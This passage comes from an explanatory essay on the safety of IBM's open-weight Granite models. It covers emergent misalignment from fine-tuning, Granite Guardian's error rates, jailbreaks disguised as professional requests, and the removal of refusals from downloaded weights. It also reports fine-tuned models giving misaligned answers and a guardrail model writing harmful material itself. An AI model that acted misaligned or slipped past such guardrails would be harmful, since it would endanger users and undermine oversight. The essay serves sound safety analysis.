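| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Model size made no clear difference, which is reassuring for Soule's small-model strategy. Matched training sets with good answers caused almost no change, so the content of the data mattered much more than fine-tuning itself. The two newest models were the least affected. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8-27B scored so low partly because its unusual design kept the adapters from reaching much of the model. They ran each combination only once and did not test any Granite models.

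Soule's idea that users could add safety training has better support. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that an adapter can make a reasoning model safer without making it reason worse. The paper treats this as separate from customizing a model that is already safe.

### Granite Libraries and Granite Switch

IBM has since built products that resemble what Soule described. Granite Libraries are collections of adapters for the Granite 4.1 models. Each adapter does one narrow job, such as rewriting a search query or checking an answer for invented facts. Granite Switch packages a model with several adapters and turns each on only when needed.

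Granite Switch can use a variant of LoRA that Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues developed at IBM (*Activated LoRA*, 2025). An ordinary adapter affects how the model processes the entire conversation, while an activated one applies only from the point where the software calls it. The original weights process everything before that point, and Greenewald and colleagues proved that the model's internal calculations there are identical to those of the unmodified model. They designed the method to save time, since the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation whenever it changes adapters.

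The design probably also helps safety. When no adapter is on, users get the original model with its safety training intact. Many of IBM's adapters return only a score or a yes-or-no verdict, which leaves little room for harmful advice. But a customer who trains an adapter to write open-ended answers is in roughly the situation that Domingues and colleagues tested.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how these adapters affect a model's safety training. IBM Research's announcement gives figures for task accuracy but none for safety. *Granite Switch 4.1 3B Preview*, a model description posted on Hugging Face from a user's account, states that the model "inherits the safety profile" of the original. It gives no test results and advises companies to do their own testing. A useful test would compare refusals and misaligned answers with each adapter on and off, including adapters that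 customers trained themselves.

### Open weights and closed fine-tuning services

Customers can also fine-tune some closed models by sending training examples to the developer and using the result through its service. But they can't run the customized model offline or move it to another supplier, because those benefits of Soule's approach require having the weights.

The risk of emergent misalignment isn't limited to open-weight models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compared GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, with two open-weight Qwen models fine-tuned with adapters. Fine-tuning on insecure code made all four less aligned. Soule's worry about brittleness therefore applies to customization in general, whether or not a model's weights are public.

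A closed developer has an extra chance to prevent the damage, because it can inspect the training examples and test the resulting model before the customer uses it. But Wang and colleagues warn that innocent-looking wrong answers could get past checks for malicious data. With an open-weight model, nobody outside the customer's company has to check anything, and the customer can deliberately remove the safeguards.

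But having the weights gives a careful customer better ways to find and prevent damage. When only 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues could already see the villain pattern growing stronger inside GPT-4o, although its answers still passed their tests. They could look inside the model because they worked at OpenAI, but customers of its fine-tuning service could not. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* also describes SafeLoRA, a method that corrects an adapter when its changes stray too far from the model's safety training. To use it, a customer needs the weights from both before and after that training, and the expertise to work with them.

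## Misuse: layered safeguards and their limits

Soule argues that a system needs several safeguards against misuse because any one of them can fail. She told Practical AI that "you always need layers of security", both to resist deliberate attacks and to make up for weaknesses in a model's safety training. On IBM's podcast that February, she had credited the idea to more than fifty years of practice in computer security.

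In IBM's *OpenAI o3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Brundage/Marcus AI bet* (2025), the podcast's host, Tim Hwang, had already asked Soule whether models might eventually be safe enough that nobody would need a second model to monitor them. Soule replied that she didn't think "anyone can guarantee safety no matter what we release". She expected developers to build more safety into the models themselves, but she still wanted an independent check on the models' outputs.

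This is good advice for a company building a product, but it depends on the company choosing the layers, installing them and wanting them to work, and someone who downloads the weights to run a scam has no reason to install any.

### How Granite Guardian works

IBM's main extra layer is Granite Guardian, which it makes by fine-tuning an ordinary Granite model to judge text. IBM released the 8-billion-parameter version 4.1 in April 2026 and still listed it on its product page in August.

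To run a check, the customer's software sends Guardian a piece of text, which IBM's documentation says can be a user's request, a model's answer or the latest turn of a conversation. It also sends a criterion in plain English, such as IBM's definition of a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Guardian returns "yes" if the text meets the criterion and "no" if it doesn't. It can also write out its reasoning first, which takes longer. The customer decides what happens next, and might block the request, log it or pass it to a member of staff.

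IBM trained Guardian to recognize general harm, social bias, jailbreaks, violence, profanity, sexual content and unethical behavior such as fraud. Some of these criteria are broad. In IBM's example of a jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a bad doctor who makes mean comments while diagnosing a headache.

Other criteria concern mistakes. Guardian can compare an answer with its source documents and flag invented facts. It can also check tool calls, the requests an AI agent sends to other software. Soule gave Practical AI the example of an agent looking up her record in a personnel database. If the agent entered Cambridge in the UK instead of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the database would return the wrong information, and nothing would alert the agent to the error.

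Guardian only reads text, so it works with any model. Soule said a customer could use it with one from OpenAI. It is a separate download, and people who run models on their own computers can install it from its own Ollama page, *Granite Guardian 4.1*. Someone who downloads only Granite's weights therefore gets no guardrail.

### How often Guardian is wrong

IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the documentation for the model, compares it with the previous version. These scores are for the faster mode, without written reasoning:

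| Task | Measure | Guardian 3.3 | Guardian 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting harmful text | F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Spotting invented facts | Balanced accuracy | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| Spotting faulty tool calls | Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Checking a user's own rules | Balanced accuracy | 0.458 | 0.844 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad items that Guardian flags and the share of good items that it passes, so guessing scores about 0.5. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that Guardian catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. An F1 of 0.79 could mean that both shares are 79%, or that Guardian catches 95% of harmful texts but only 68% of its alarms are correct. A bank would want to know which is true, and it can't tell from IBM's scores. The new version is much better at checking customers' own rules, such as limits on length, but no better at spotting harm.

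IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that earlier versions of Guardian took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a test created by researchers at the European Commission. But a customer can't tell from a high rank how many harmful requests will get past Guardian.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts and measured the two kinds of error separately. Guardian 3.3 caught 77% of the harmful prompts and passed 88% of the harmless ones, and only two models were more accurate overall. Most of the prompts came from public collections, which developers may have used in training. Guardian was 85% accurate on the public prompts but 47% accurate on the 145 written for the study. All but ten of the new prompts were meant to be harmful, so Guardian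 missed about half of the harmful ones or slightly more.

Many of the new prompts hid a harmful aim behind a professional excuse. In one, the user claimed to work for a supplier and asked how to access the company's vendor database. An honest supplier might ask the same thing, so part of the drop may reflect disagreement about which requests a guardrail should block.

Young also found that in about 11% of cases, the smaller Guardian 3.2 answered the prompt instead of judging it, and sometimes wrote the harmful material itself. IBM warns customers to use Guardian only for yes-or-no scoring, and says attacks may still cause unsafe output.

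False alarms can also be common. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which describes a competing classifier, reports that Guardian 3.3 flagged 55% of 532 items labeled safe in a public dataset. The competing classifier flagged 47% of the same items, so the items were probably unusually difficult or badly labeled.

IBM recommends the full Guardian for monitoring and spot checks, where some cost and delay are acceptable. For faster filtering, it suggests a much smaller model that detects hate, abuse and profanity. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested that filter on matched tiers of biology requests and found that it did not distinguish between the tiers. This is unsurprising, since a dangerous question about a virus can be polite. A company that chose the small filter for speed would have little protection against this kind of misuse.

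### A worked example

Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to a company's assistant. If the guardrail catches 90% of them, 100 reach the model. If the model refuses 80% of those, 20 get through.

If someone runs the downloaded weights without the guardrail, the model receives all 1,000 requests, refuses 800 and answers 200. If that person has also trained away the refusals, it answers all 1,000.

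The figure of 20 holds only if the guardrail and the model fail independently. A cover story that gets past one may well get past the other. If the model would answer every request that the guardrail missed, 100 would get through instead of 20. Guardian and Granite may be especially likely to fail on the same requests, because IBM builds Guardian from a Granite model. A customer might get more protection by pairing Granite with another company's guardrail, though this is an inference and not a measured result.

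The 90% is also higher than the 77% that Young measured for Guardian 3.3. At 77%, about 46 requests would get through even if the failures were independent. With Young's new prompts, roughly 100 or more would get through.

A hostile user who has the weights can run the model without either layer. The layers protect a business that wants them, but neither they nor Granite's license binds anyone else.

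IBM's bounty program also focuses on the protected system. IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* announced rewards totaling up to $100,000 for people who find ways to make Granite misbehave, with Guardian in place from the start. IBM planned to use the successful attacks to improve Granite's safety training. This test is useful to business customers, but it reveals little about what someone could do with the weights alone.

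### What Soule leaves unanswered

Soule does not seem to have said publicly what should stop someone who downloads a model to do harm. She did not address the question on Practical AI or in IBM's podcast episodes on o3, DeepSeek-R1 and emergent misalignment, and none of the hosts asked her directly.

Soule came closest to discussing misuse in IBM's *DeepSeek facts vs. hype, model distillation and open-source competition*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released the weights of R1, which she called the most capable open model to date. She said people could now use it "indiscriminately", but she meant using its answers to train smaller models, which she welcomed. She also expected companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, to keep their largest models private because of their incentives and investment plans. She did not mention the danger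 of releasing such models.

Other people have made arguments that she could use.

### Marginal risk

One view is that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to the harm people could already do with other tools. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk. The AI company Thinking Machines describes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* how it applied this test to its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

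Because Thinking Machines assumed that people could remove the models' refusals, it trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on tasks related to hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions were about as capable as open models that people could already download. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release and found no meaningful increase in risk. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

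Granite would presumably pass this test fairly easily, because a criminal who wants expert technical help can find better models for free. The largest Granite 4.1 model gets about one question in five wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that no longer distinguishes the strongest models from one another.

However, some crimes depend more on volume than expertise. A small, cheap model may be good enough to write thousands of scam messages. Chris Hay, an IBM engineer, made a related point on the podcast about o3, warning that people could "get into a lot of trouble very, very quickly" with a tiny model that had access to tools. Still, other small models can do the same work, so Granite probably adds little risk.

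Marginal risk is a less reliable test for a whole industry, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. If each developer checks only that its model adds little danger beyond those already available, the total risk could grow a great deal without any release failing the test. Thinking Machines recognizes part of this problem. It did not think it was enough that Inkling didn't advance dangerous capabilities, and also asked whether the model made existing ones easier to use.

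### The value to defenders

Ben Brooks, speaking on a Lawfare podcast, questioned the assumption that restricting models is the main or even only effective defense against catastrophic misuse. Software companies can fix security flaws, for example, and laboratories can control access to dangerous materials. Open models may help people build some of these defenses.

Thinking Machines cites three uses of open-weight models. The team that won a cybersecurity competition run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI built guardrail models from its own open-weight models. Researchers studied open weights directly and learned how easily a model's refusals fail.

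It is hard to know whether defenders or attackers gain more from open weights. Defenders have to fix many systems, while an attacker may need only one unfixed system. Developers can help defenders without publishing the weights, as Anthropic did with its restricted release of Mythos. The value to defenders is therefore a strong argument for giving them access, but a weaker one for giving it to everyone.

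The best reply is probably that a company's list of approved defenders will leave people out. A small hospital or an unknown researcher may need the model as much as a large software company does. With an open release, they can get it without anyone's permission. This fits the case for wide scrutiny that IBM's Rob Thomas made in April 2026.

### The case for caution

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that open-weight models have "no undo button". The developer of a closed model who discovers misuse can suspend accounts, strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

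People can weaken a model's safeguards by accident during customization, and they can also remove them deliberately at little cost. License terms are a poor substitute for these safeguards. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited.

They acknowledged in July 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. This is only moderately reassuring about the models available then, because developers can't watch what people do with downloaded copies and may miss smaller harms. Newer models are also more capable. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and written working attacks without human guidance.

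Mythos is a closed model, but open models don't stay far behind. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Oxide and Friends*, wrote in July that the open-weight Kimi K3 could stand "toe-to-toe" with closed frontier models. That is one commentator's overall judgment, and it doesn't establish that Kimi K3 matches Mythos at hacking. Still, after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, defenders may now have only months before it appears in a model anyone can download.

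### Safeguards that might survive

A more durable safeguard would be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Thinking Machines cites *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, among the early evidence for this. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The resulting models did worse on tests of harmful abilities, but their unrelated abilities were unaffected.

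This method has an advantage over refusals because a user can't uncover knowledge the model never learned. But a determined user might supply that knowledge by giving the model the missing documents. Thinking Machines also warns that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what its developer had removed, and calls the method an open research question.

Filtering is probably better suited to biology than to hacking. Much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific experimental results and procedures, which appear in specific documents. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model much less useful.

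### Staged release and IBM's approach

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A developer might first host the model on its own servers for a small group, then open a monitored service to the public. It could also let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights. At each stage, the developer can watch for misuse and revoke access, and defenders have time to prepare. The developer would publish the weights only if the evidence supports doing so, and some models' weights might never be published.

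Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this plan because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker. It admits it has not settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. Inkling was a relatively easy case because stronger open models already existed.

IBM's approach is simpler. It says it tests Granite with both single attacks and longer conversations in which the attacker adapts. It then publishes the weights for everyone and offers Guardian as an optional extra. A long series of stages would probably delay useful work with small office models without preventing much harm. But IBM does not appear to have published a test of Granite with its refusals removed, whereas Thinking Machines published one for Inkling. It is reasonable to guess that a hostile user would gain little from Granite, and such a test would provide direct evidence.

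### From Granite to much stronger models

Soule's claim that open development is more responsible was about the technology as a whole. But the best reasons not to worry about Granite are that its abilities are limited and that stronger models are already freely available. Neither reason would apply to an open release of the world's most capable model. Someone who removed its refusals would have a better tool than any previously available, and the developer could not recall the model.

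On the o3 episode, Soule's IBM colleague Kush Varshney, who works on AI governance, described a more cautious principle called the "gradient of release", in which developers may need to release more powerful models more slowly. He credited the idea to Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soule, who was also on the episode, did not say whether she agreed.

Soule can't easily limit her case to small models because, as she has conceded, good small models depend on large ones. In the DeepSeek episode, she welcomed the growing supply of powerful open models for this purpose. A developer could provide some of the same benefit by keeping a large model on its own servers and licensing others to train on its answers. But the makers of small models would then depend on a few large companies for permission, a dependence that open release avoids.
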